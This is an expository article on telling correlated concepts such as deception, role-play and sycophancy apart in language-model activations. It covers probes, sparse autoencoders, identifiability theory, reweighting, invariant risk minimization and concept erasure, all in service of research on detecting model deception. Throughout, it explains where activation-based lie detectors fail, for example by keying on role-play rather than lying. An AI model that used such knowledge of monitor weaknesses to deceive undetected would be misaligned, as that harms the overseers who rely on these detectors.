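# Telling correlated concepts apart in a language model's activations

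## Concepts, activations and what it means to identify one

A large language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers use to predict the next token. Safety researchers study activations because a false statement looks the same in the output whether the model is mistaken or lying. If the two cases differ inside the model, a fairly simple tool might detect the difference. Researchers call the properties they hope to detect this way concepts. Examples include deception, harmfulness and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

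These concepts tend to occur together, which makes it hard to know what such a tool has found. The deception detector that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025 is an example. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes its training examples as simple role-play scenes that give a character a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The detector learns to tell from the activations which of the two the model did. The scenes are a sensible way to get a model to lie on demand, but they pair lying with a character who has a motive to lie, so the detector could have learned to respond to the lying, to the part the model is playing, or to both.

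To test such detectors on role-play, von Klinski and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answer factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.941. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) However, every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the assistant's, so a detector that only distinguished characters from the assistant would have scored 1. When the researchers placed both answers under the same character's prompt, the score fell to 0.819. That is still well above guessing, so the detector does pick up something about truth. It also picks up something else, but the drop does not show exactly what, because under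 the shared prompt the true answer is also less likely and disobeys the instructions.

### A picture with two concepts

Most work in this area assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each concept. This is called the linear representation assumption. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a matrix equation, which in the notation used here is h = Ac. Here h is the activation, c lists the value of every concept, and each column of the matrix A is a concept direction, the vector along which the activation moves when that concept changes and all the others stay fixed.

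Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and represented only two concepts, deception and role-play, each either absent (0) or present (1). Deception adds (1, 0) to the activation, and role-play adds (1, 1). A detector multiplies each of the activation's numbers by a weight and sums the results.

| What the model is doing | Activation | Score with weights (1, −1) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
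|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Deceiving, no role-play | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Role-play, no deception | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The weights (1, −1) give a perfect deception detector and the weights (0, 1) a perfect role-play detector. The deception detector's weights differ from deception's own direction, (1, 0), because role-play also raises the first number, and subtracting the second cancels that effect. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the vector used to read a concept and the vector used to move the activation along it are different kinds of object, even though software stores both as the same sort of array. Equating them requires an extra choice about how to measure lengths and angles.

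*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the assumption, that every concept has a direction, from a weak one, that some do. The strong version is false because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including studies that report directions for truthfulness, sycophancy and deception, but it is so loose that hardly any result could count against it.

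The choice of concept also matters. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello. A linear detector could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. So linearity is best treated as a claim about one concept at one layer of one model. The main theoretical arguments for it cover only the last layer, while deception detectors mostly use layers near the middle.

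### Superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders

Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how small networks do this by giving concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The concepts interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable because few concepts are active at once.

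Suppose a third concept, "the text is in French", adds (0, 1). An activation of (1, 1) could then come from either role-play alone or deception in French, and no set of weights can tell the two apart. Role-play alone is the better guess if concepts are rarely active together, but that guess will often be wrong if the model often deceives in French.

One of the two main tools for recovering concepts is the probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, includes both common kinds, logistic regression and difference-in-means. Logistic regression learns weights w and an offset b, and turns the score w·h + b for an activation h into a probability of deception. The difference-in-means probe needs no fitting, because its weights are the average deceptive activation minus the average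 honest one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It encodes each activation as a list of mostly zero values, one for each unit, or latent. It then reconstructs the activation by adding up the latents' directions in proportion to those values. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Someone still has to look at the text on which a latent fires and decide what it stands for, and the training objective does not require it to match any concept.

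### Two grades of identifiability

Joshi and colleagues call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true concepts up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. More data does not help a method that is not identifiable, because several different answers fit the data equally well.

The algebra is short. Take any invertible matrix L. Then

h = Ac = (AL)(L⁻¹c),

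so the remixed dictionary AL, with the remixed values L⁻¹c, rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the true one. Joshi and colleagues prove that without a sparsity requirement their method can do no better than this. It recovers the concepts up to some unknown invertible mixing, a grade called linear identifiability.

In the two-concept picture, one such remix uses the activation's own two numbers as its units, with the dictionary directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rebuilds every activation perfectly. Its second unit equals 1 exactly when role-play is present, so anyone inspecting it would label it "role-play". But that unit's direction, (0, 1), is role-play minus deception. Adding it to the activation of a model that is deceiving changes (1, 0) to (1, 1), which turns role-play on and deception off. The first unit has the opposite defect. Its direction is pure deception, but its value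 also rises with role-play.

Linear identifiability fixes the space that the concepts span, and a linear probe works just as well on the remixed values. But it doesn't single out a direction within that space. Any nonzero vector in the span of the concept directions appears in some equally good dictionary, so the phrase "the deception direction" doesn't refer to any particular direction. This matters for steering, the practice of adding a direction to the activations to change what a model does. Joshi and colleagues conclude that under linear identifiability, steering with a single learned direction may change every concept at once.

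The stronger grade of identification allows the learned directions to differ from the true concept directions only in order and scale. Each learned direction then lies along exactly one true concept direction, so it makes sense to name it. Someone still has to choose the name, using labels or by reading examples.

Sparsity is one way to reach this grade. Yao and colleagues point out that penalising each latent's activity leaves only reorderings and sign changes as permissible remixes. In the example, representing role-play alone takes two active units in the remixed dictionary but one in the true dictionary, so a preference for fewer active units favours the true dictionary. Whether it always does depends on how the concepts occur together.

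### Where the entanglement comes from

Two concepts can be correlated in the model's training text or in the data a researcher uses to fit a probe or an SAE, or their definitions can overlap. These three problems need quite different remedies, though people often discuss them as one.

If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training text, a model may never form separate representations of them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on six artificial features in three pairs, where the two members of a pair always switched on together. When the features were rare, the network gave all six their own directions and put the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the members of each pair merged. When the network has room for only one of two features a and b, it stores their sum, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference, (a − b)/√2. If a model has merged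 deception with a correlated concept in this way, no labels or method can separate them at that layer, because the activation does not contain the difference.

Less drastic outcomes are possible. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of which words, out of 10,000, occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together got similar directions, particularly when the network had little space, and this overlap helped the network use the presence of "December" to reconstruct "Christmas". Two concepts with similar directions are still separable in principle, but separating them is harder. If role-play added (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), a deception detector that ignored role-play would need the weights (1, −10), which would multiply any noise in the second number by ten. Results from these toy networks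 do not settle which outcome applies to deception in a large model.

The fitting data can cause a separate problem, which is easier to fix because collecting better examples solves it. A model may represent two concepts distinctly even though the researcher's examples always present them together. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept has its own direction, the direction researchers recover from contrasting examples may also capture whatever else appears with the concept in those examples.

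It is often hard to tell whether the problem is in the data or in the model's representations. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a difference-in-means direction fitted for sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering with it also reduced the model's agreement with correct statements, by 30% under a neutrally worded prompt. The data alone could explain this, because sycophantic examples are also examples of agreement, but the model could also represent sycophancy and agreement together.

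Finally, concepts can overlap because of how they are defined. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's claim even when it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying when it states something that contradicts the default assistant's belief. Under these definitions, sycophantic agreement about a fact is more or less always a lie, so nobody can collect examples of it without deceit. Sycophantic praise is different, since a model can flatter a user and still answer correctly. The only way to separate sycophantic agreement from lying is to redefine the concepts, for example by asking separately whether a statement is false and whether the model made it to please the user.

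The opening case also depends on how lying is defined. A model that plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat is lying by von Klinski and colleagues' definition. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character. If the definition went by the character's beliefs instead, the model would be telling the truth.

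### Correlation and prediction

The problem is much worse when the correlation in the data is complete. Suppose that deception and role-play always occur together in the fitting data, so the data contains only the activations (0, 0) and (2, 1). The weights (1, −1) separate these two points perfectly, but so do the weights (0, 1), which ignore deception. Both probes score an AUROC of 1, so the data gives no reason to choose one over the other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts don't occur together are enough in theory. The requirement that each concept sometimes occurs without the other is called overlap.

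Even when the data include every combination of two concepts, some methods fail to separate them. Suppose deception's direction is (1, 0) and role-play's is (1, 1), and there are 100 noise-free examples: 40 with both concepts, 40 with neither, 10 with deception alone and 10 with role-play alone. An ordinary least-squares fit of the deception label returns exactly (1, −1). The difference in means returns (1.6, 0.6), which is deception's direction plus 0.6 times role-play's. Used as a probe, it gives role-play alone a score of 2.2 and deception alone a score of 1.6, so it ranks the two informative cases in the wrong order. Its AUROC on the full set is still 0.96, because 80 of the 100 examples have both concepts or neither.

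A high score therefore shows that a probe predicts the label on that mixture of examples, but not that it has identified the concept. Predicting the label and identifying the concept can conflict. When activations are noisy and two concepts are correlated, the best predictor of one will usually rely partly on the other, because the other is real evidence in that data. A researcher who picks the probe with the best held-out accuracy on the same mixture is then selecting for a probe that combines the two concepts.

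A direction that blends correlated concepts is good enough for some purposes, such as flagging conversations for human review, as long as the conversations keep resembling the data used to fit it. A claim that a model is not deceiving anyone requires separating deception from the concepts correlated with it, and it requires more evidence than a direction labeled "deception". Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying, deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

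## Theory of labelled probes: what labels can settle

A researcher with labels knows which examples contain deception, but still has to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to it. How well this works depends on what else varies in the data, and a small example is enough to compute the effect exactly.

Let D equal 1 when the model deceives and 0 when it does not, and let R record role-play in the same way. Each is present in half of the examples, and they agree in 90% of them. So 45% of the examples have both, 45% have neither, 5% have deception alone and 5% have role-play alone. The activation is

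h = Du + Rv + noise,

where the concept directions u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, and the noise is bell-shaped with the same variance s in every direction. Perpendicular directions keep the geometry out of the way. The weights u respond to deception and ignore role-play entirely, so any weight that a probe puts on v shows that it uses role-play as a stand-in for deception.

### What the two common probes learn

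*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both of the usual probes, logistic regression and difference in means, and points out that with paired examples the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. Here the deceptive and honest examples don't share role-play. It is present in 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones, so the difference in means is on average

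u + (0.9 − 0.1)v = u + 0.8v.

More examples of the same kind only pin down this mixture more precisely.

Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but a least-squares fit of D to the activations behaves similarly and does have one. Its weights are the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix times their covariance with D. Along u and v, each coordinate has variance 0.25 + s, the covariance between the two is 0.2, and their covariances with D are 0.25 and 0.2. Solving the two equations gives weights in the proportion 0.0225 + 0.25s on u to 0.2s on v, so the weight on v relative to u is

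0.2s / (0.0225 + 0.25s).

This is 0 without noise, 0.40 at s = 0.09 and 0.59 at s = 0.25. As the noise grows, it approaches 0.8, the value for the difference in means.

The table compares three sets of weights at s = 0.09. Each threshold lies halfway between the average scores for "neither" and "both". Each cell gives the average score for one type of example and, in brackets, the share of those examples on the wrong side of the threshold.

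| Example | Share of data | u alone (threshold 0.5) | Least squares, u + 0.4v (threshold 0.7) | Difference in means, u + 0.8v (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0 (4.8%) | 0 (1.5%) | 0 (1.0%) |
| Role-play alone | 5% | 0 (4.8%) | 0.4 (17.7%) | 0.8 (39.7%) |
| Deception alone | 5% | 1 (4.8%) | 1 (17.7%) | 1 (39.7%) |
| Both | 45% | 1 (4.8%) | 1.4 (1.5%) | 1.8 (1.0%) |
| All examples | 100% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

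The least-squares probe wrongly flags 17.7% of honest role-play, almost four times the share that the weights u would flag, and it misses 17.7% of deception outside role-play. It still has the lowest overall error, because these exceptions are rare and it does better on all other cases. The difference in means gets 40% of the exceptions wrong and still has the same overall error as u.

This complicates the common advice not to use a classifier's weights as an estimate of a concept's direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that the weights are a poor estimate because the classifier also adjusts them to cancel unrelated variation. They recommend regressing the activations on the label instead, which for a yes/no label gives the difference in means. In an image model trained on three controlled datasets, that estimate was closer to the true direction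 at every layer they tested, although the classifier separated the examples better. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes a similar case against logistic regression, using the example of a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to truth's.

In both arguments the interfering feature is independent of the label. If the feature is correlated with the label, the difference in means includes it in proportion to the correlation, and with little noise the least-squares weights in this example are the better guide. *The Geometry of Truth* also offers a version of the difference in means corrected by the covariance matrix. Here the corrected version has exactly the same direction as least squares, so it gives role-play just as much weight. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), which aims to isolate correlated concepts, starts from the uncorrected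 difference in means and separates the concepts in a further step.

### Why noise makes the best predictor lean on role-play

The weight on v simplifies to 0.8 × s/(s + 0.09), where 0.09 is the variance that role-play still has among examples with the same value of D. Without noise, the coordinate along u gives D exactly, so role-play adds no information. With noise, an example with an intermediate u coordinate could be either deceptive or honest. In that case, a high v coordinate makes deception much more likely, since nine in ten role-playing examples are deceptive.

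Social scientists face the same problem when they control for a variable that they measure badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate a summer in which hot days raise both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between the two. When they control instead for people's noisy ratings of the heat, ice-cream sales still seem to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations, each with 120 observations. Larger samples make this mistake more common, because they make the leftover association easier to detect. In the deception example, the u coordinate corresponds to the heat rating and the v coordinate to ice-cream sales.

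Regularisation has a similar effect. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to stop a probe from fitting accidents of the training set, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes its fairly strong penalty from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception detector. In the least-squares version, a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights changes the direction exactly as extra noise of variance λ would, so a penalty of 0.09 gives u + 0.4v even on noise-free activations. The numbers don't apply directly to logistic regression, but its direction also moves towards the difference in means as the penalty grows. A researcher who regularises more heavily to make a probe robust may therefore make it depend more on role-play.

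### What the exceptions are worth

When D and R agree in every example, the data cannot separate them, as in the two-concept picture earlier. The activation becomes h = D(u + v) + noise, and any way of dividing the sum u + v between the two concepts fits equally well.

Labels can separate the two concepts when some examples contain one without the other. If the concepts' effects add, one kind of exception is enough, such as role-play without deception. Comparing examples of role-play alone with examples of neither gives v, the effect of role-play. Subtracting v from the difference between examples of both and examples of neither leaves u, the effect of deception. If deception has a different effect inside role-play than outside it, the researcher needs examples of all four combinations.

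The more correlated two concepts are, the more labelled examples it takes to tell them apart. If a researcher regresses the activations on labels for both concepts, the variance of the estimated deception direction is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the labels. Reaching a given precision therefore takes 1/(1 − r²) times as many examples as it would with uncorrelated concepts. This factor is 2.8 in the running example, where r is 0.8, and rises to about 5 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99. For concepts that are each present half the time, a correlation of 0.99 means the labels agree in 99.5% of examples. A set of 1,000 then has about five exceptions, which provide nearly all the information for distinguishing the concepts.

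Moderate correlations matter much less. At r = 0.5, a probe needs a third more labelled examples to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated concepts, and the least-squares probe at s = 0.09 puts a relative weight of only 0.16 on role-play. This fits the results of Mueller and colleagues, who varied the correlation between concepts such as sentiment and topic in synthetic sentences. Their probes recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse.

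### A perfectly predictive direction is not enough

So far the probe has relied on role-play because this improved its predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use the wrong features even when they do not improve its accuracy.

The conditions are deliberately favourable. The representation is fixed and keeps the concept's own features in separate coordinates from all others, and those features alone classify every training example correctly. The probe maximises the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. With enough training, logistic regression without a penalty reaches the same solution if some set of weights separates the examples perfectly.

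Kumar and colleagues' third assumption is about the examples closest to the boundary of the clean probe, which is the best probe that uses only the concept's own features. They assume that the other features also predict the label correctly on these few examples. Under these assumptions, they prove that the maximum-margin probe always puts some weight on the other features. They do this by shifting the clean probe's weights slightly towards those features. Every one of the closest examples moves further from the boundary, and the rest were far enough away to stay outside the old margin. The margin therefore grows, so the clean probe cannot have been the maximum-margin probe.

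This version of the running example measures each coordinate from its midpoint, leaves out the noise, and lets deception vary in strength. Ordinary examples lie at (0.5, 0.5) when both concepts are present and at (−0.5, −0.5) when neither is. The exceptions happen to be clearer cases of deception or honesty, with deception alone at (1, −0.5) and role-play alone at (−1, 0.5). The weights u classify all these examples correctly with a margin of 0.5, but the weights u + 0.5v do so with a margin of 0.67, so the training procedure selects u + 0.5v. These weights then misclassify a later example of role-play that is only slightly honest, say at (−0.2, 0.5), as deceptive, while u classifies it correctly.

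If the exceptions had been as close to the boundary as the other examples, at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), any weight on v would have reduced the margin, and u alone would have been the best direction. Kumar and colleagues show that when the concept has a single feature, their condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The outcome depends on which concepts occur together in the hardest examples, which a correlation computed over the whole dataset can miss. The lemma guarantees a nonzero weight on the other features but not a large one, and a tiny weight would be harmless.

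The lemma assumes perfect separation, which is common in practice because activations have thousands of coordinates and labelled sets are often small. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 visual concepts to an image classifier's activations, using 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. Every training set was perfectly separable.

They also ran an experiment that suggests probes can rely heavily on the wrong features. After training a probe for, say, horses, they collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples, so none of its training images contained a horse. On real test images, the second kind of probe detected the concepts with 74% average accuracy, against 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average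 cosine similarity of 0.62, but some of that similarity is built in, because the second probe's positive examples were the first probe's errors. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain this way, because those test images do contain the concept, and a probe trained only on features that accompany it still detects it most of the time.

Kumar and colleagues suggest a simple check, the spuriousness score. It compares a probe's accuracy on the exceptions with that of a clean probe, which is trained on examples that all have the same value of the other concept. The score is the absolute value of 1 minus the ratio of the two accuracies. At s = 0.09, the score is 0.14 for the least-squares probe and 0.37 for the difference in means, whose overall accuracy looked the same as u's. Computing the score requires labels for both concepts.

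### Labelling both concepts, and reweighting

With those labels, a researcher can also correct the probe. Regressing the activations on D and R together gives u and v on average, unless D and R are perfectly correlated. In effect, the regression compares deceptive and honest examples with the same role-play status. The researcher can then choose weights that respond to u and ignore v. On the original mixture, the resulting detector has an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for the least-squares probe, because it does not use role-play as evidence.

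The researcher must know beforehand to label role-play, because any correlated concept left unlabelled stays in the estimate. The labels also have to be accurate. If a random 10% of the role-play labels are wrong, the regression attributes part of role-play's effect to deception and returns u + 0.49v as the deception direction, however large the dataset. Westfall and Yarkoni's heat rating causes the same kind of error. Careful annotators can easily disagree on one case in ten when labelling concepts like role-play and sycophancy.

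The same labels can also be used to weight the examples so that all four combinations count equally. The concepts are uncorrelated in the weighted data, so the difference in means and the least-squares probe both point along u. The weights here are 5 for each exception and 0.56 for each ordinary example, which reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the original, or exactly 1 − r². This is the same loss as in regression on both labels. If the concept directions are not perpendicular, noise will still tilt the least-squares weights even after reweighting.

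Reweighting has a worse problem when the training examples are perfectly separable. A maximum-margin probe depends only on the examples closest to its boundary, and counting one of them five times doesn't move it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) analyses this problem in data with a true feature, a spurious one and a very large number of noise dimensions. Reweighted logistic regression favours the true feature in low dimensions, but in very high dimensions both reweighted and ordinary logistic regression lead to maximum-margin classifiers. In some settings, these misclassify more than two-thirds of the worst-off group, which is worse than guessing. Penalising large probe weights or stopping training early prevents the probe from reaching the maximum-margin solution, so reweighting has some effect. If researchers can collect new data,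 balancing the four combinations from the start works better, although this takes careful design for real pairs of safety concepts.

### Comparing several environments

Sometimes nobody has labelled role-play, but the data come from several sources, or environments, in which its correlation with deception differs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes finding a representation of the data on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Suppose that deception and role-play agree in 90% of examples in one environment and 95% in another, with s = 0.09 in both. Least-squares probes fitted separately in each environment put relative weights of 0.40 and 0.59 on v, whereas a probe that can read only the u coordinate has the same best slope, 0.74, in both. This difference in stability is the hint that the method relies on.

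The method requires that the researcher know which environment each example comes from, that deception's relation to the activations stay the same across environments while the concepts correlated with it vary, and that there be enough environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a linear model whose features are normally distributed given the label. It proves that the method finds the right predictor if the environments outnumber the dimensions along which the unwanted features vary. With fewer, some predictor that relies on unwanted features satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower error than the right one, so the method ranks it higher.

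It isn't clear how many environments are needed in practice. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two were often enough in its experiments, though its theory requires many more. Rosenfeld and colleagues think environments are unlikely to outnumber the varying dimensions in complex data, and activations with thousands of coordinates can contain many correlated features. Their result for nonlinear representations is more pessimistic, since a predictor can match the right one on almost all the training data and still rely on the unwanted features in any environment that differs enough from those in training.

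Even the small example, with one unwanted direction and two environments, has a false solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this example because role-play is a yes/no concept. A probe that reads only u + 0.69v has a best slope of 0.5 whatever the rate of agreement, so it passes the test, as u does. Its average squared error over the two environments is also lower than u's (0.052 against 0.066), so the method would choose it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) traces a failure of this kind to the practical form of the condition, which accepts predictors that are not invariant in the full sense. Adding environments with other rates of agreement would not rule out this solution, but the method might be less likely to choose it if deception and role-play rarely agreed in some of them.

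### Erasing the correlated concept

The remaining idea is to remove role-play from the activations first and then fit a deception probe to what is left. An early method, null-space projection, trains a probe for the unwanted concept, deletes the probe's direction, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues' lemma implies that this probe will often use the wanted features too, so the first deletion damages them and later deletions cannot undo the damage. They tested the method on text classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. On a dataset of sentence pairs where the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero.

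*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with an exact solution. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a concept, under any convex loss, if and only if the activations have the same mean with and without the concept, or equivalently, zero covariance with it. An eraser that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant meets this condition exactly when the matrix sends the original covariance to zero. Among such erasers, LEACE changes the activations least. It needs labels only for the concept being removed.

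In the running example, the covariance of the activations with role-play is 0.2u + 0.25v, so any such eraser must remove the direction 0.8u + v. This direction is mostly role-play but includes a good deal of deception. Within the plane of the two concepts, a linear probe can then read only the direction u − 0.8v. On that direction, examples with deception alone score 1, those with role-play alone score −0.8, those with both score 0.2, and those with neither score 0. The probe is now excellent on the exceptions but poor on the ordinary examples. At s = 0.09, it gets about 40% of the ordinary examples wrong, and 36% of all examples.

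*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) tries to avoid this loss with SPLICE, an eraser that also keeps the covariance between the activations and the wanted label unchanged. This can help when a frozen model uses the edited activations, or when the new probe is regularised. But the paper also proves that if two erasers delete the same directions, a linear probe refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. In the example, a refitted probe could still use only u − 0.8v.

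He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that the trouble lies in the goal. They split the covariance with the unwanted concept into a part that exists among examples with the same wanted label and a part that arises because the two labels are associated. For role-play and deception the split is

0.2u + 0.25v = 0.09v + 0.2(u + 0.8v).

The first part is the signal of role-play itself. The second part arises because deceptive examples usually involve role-play, so any signal of deception also predicts role-play. Hiding role-play from every linear predictor therefore requires cancelling the second part too. He and colleagues prove that when two yes/no labels are associated, an erasure that hides one label both in the whole dataset and within each group defined by the other label must also destroy the linear signal for that other label.

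Their remedy, TC-LEACE, removes only the first part, so in the example it deletes v and leaves u untouched. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the wanted label was a collapsed lung and the unwanted one a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the collapse. A linear probe for the collapsed lung scored an AUROC of 0.907 on the original image embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. After LEACE, treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as deception within role-play does in the example. A small neural network still scored 0.897 after LEACE, so most of the information remained in a form that linear probes can't use.

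LEACE also did not fully hide the tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker could still detect them with an AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE. If a linear probe for tubes is trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, it scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so this common check is no evidence that the erasure worked. The benefit of TC-LEACE also depends on a strong association between the two concepts. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the benefit appeared mainly in the most strongly associated third, and the planned test over all pairs was not statistically significant.

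TC-LEACE needs labels for both concepts on the same examples, and all four combinations have to occur. In the X-ray data, only about 100 of the images available for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and the method had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from them. This kind of erasure still needs exceptions, and a researcher with such labels for deception and role-play could estimate u directly by regressing the activations on both labels.

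## Theory without labels: assumptions that allow dependent concepts to be recovered

Methods that work without labels might find concepts correlated with deception that nobody has thought to label. But activations alone never determine the concepts behind them, so every such method also needs an assumption. The traditional assumption is that the concepts are independent, which is false for pairs like deception and role-play, and theorists have proposed several replacements.

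### Why activations alone do not settle the concepts

Suppose two concepts have independent, bell-shaped (Gaussian) strengths c₁ and c₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions of length 1. The activations then form a round cloud. Now define two new quantities:

c₁′ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and c₂′ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

These are also Gaussian with variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly Gaussian quantities means they are independent. If we rotate the dictionary directions by the same 45 degrees, the new quantities reconstruct every activation exactly. Any other angle also works, so infinitely many pairs of "concepts" fit the same data.

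With linear representations, only Gaussian concepts cause this problem. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) restates a classical theorem about independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for a linear transformation of the activations whose output coordinates are independent. If the true concepts are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and their directions are linearly independent, then any such transformation recovers the concepts up to order and scale. For example, two independent concepts that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Its coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its maximum, the other has to be 0.

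If the representation can be curved, the same problem arises for every continuous distribution. We can convert the values of two independent concepts to percentiles, convert the percentiles to Gaussian values, rotate those, and then undo the two conversions. The results have the same joint distribution as the original concepts, but each depends on both concepts. Assuming independence is therefore not enough on its own to recover concepts from unlabelled data, even when the assumption is true. Leemann and colleagues credit the general impossibility result to Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) and Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019), among others.

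Looking for independence is harmful when the concepts are correlated. In the running example from the previous section, deception and role-play agree in 90% of examples and have perpendicular directions u and v. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions with uncorrelated coordinates. Because the two concepts are correlated, it returns the mixtures u + v and u − v instead of u and v.

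Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this for models that generate data from hidden units. Such models usually have an independent prior, meaning they draw each unit's value independently of the others. Suppose the true concepts are dependent, and some smooth, reversible map turns their distribution into the prior. Then a model can match the distribution of the data perfectly only if its units mix the concepts. The correct decomposition therefore fits the data worse than many wrong ones do, whereas in the impossibility results for independent concepts it fits equally well.

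An on/off version of the running example shows why. Deception and role-play are both present in 45% of examples, both absent in 45%, and each present alone in 5%. A model with independent units for the two concepts, each on half the time, generates all four combinations equally often, so its log-likelihood is 0.53 bits per example lower than that of a model that matches the real proportions. Two independent units can match them exactly if one represents deception and the other represents whether role-play agrees with deception, which it does 90% of the time whether or not deception is present. Training for likelihood therefore favours these units, although the second represents neither concept.

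Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models and found that the other biases of popular methods did not overcome this problem. In one experiment, they correlated the size of an object with the viewing angle in rendered scenes. Of 180 models, even the one that best separated the concepts had two units that each encoded a mixture of size and angle. One unit varied along the line on which size and angle rise together, and the other varied across it, much like the sum and difference in the example. A small number of labels after training separated the two concepts.

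### Independent support

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, replace independence with a condition on support, the set of combinations of concept values that can occur. Two concepts have independent support if the values that one can take do not depend on the value of the other. For concepts that vary in strength, the possible combinations then fill a rectangle. The condition doesn't restrict how often each combination occurs, so the concepts can be strongly correlated.

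They give a causal argument for expecting real concepts to have independent support. Suppose two concepts do not affect each other and are correlated only because they share a cause, such as the kind of conversation. The concepts must then have independent support if the shared cause makes some combinations rare but none impossible. This condition is called positivity.

Wang and Jordan illustrate how this identifies concepts using two concepts, one ranging over [1, 2] and the other over [0, 2]. If we replace them with their sum and difference, the range of the difference depends on the sum. When the sum is 4, both concepts must be at 2, so the difference is 0. When the sum is 1, the concepts must be at 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. When the sum is 2.5, the difference can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. This dependence shows that the sum and difference are not the original concepts.

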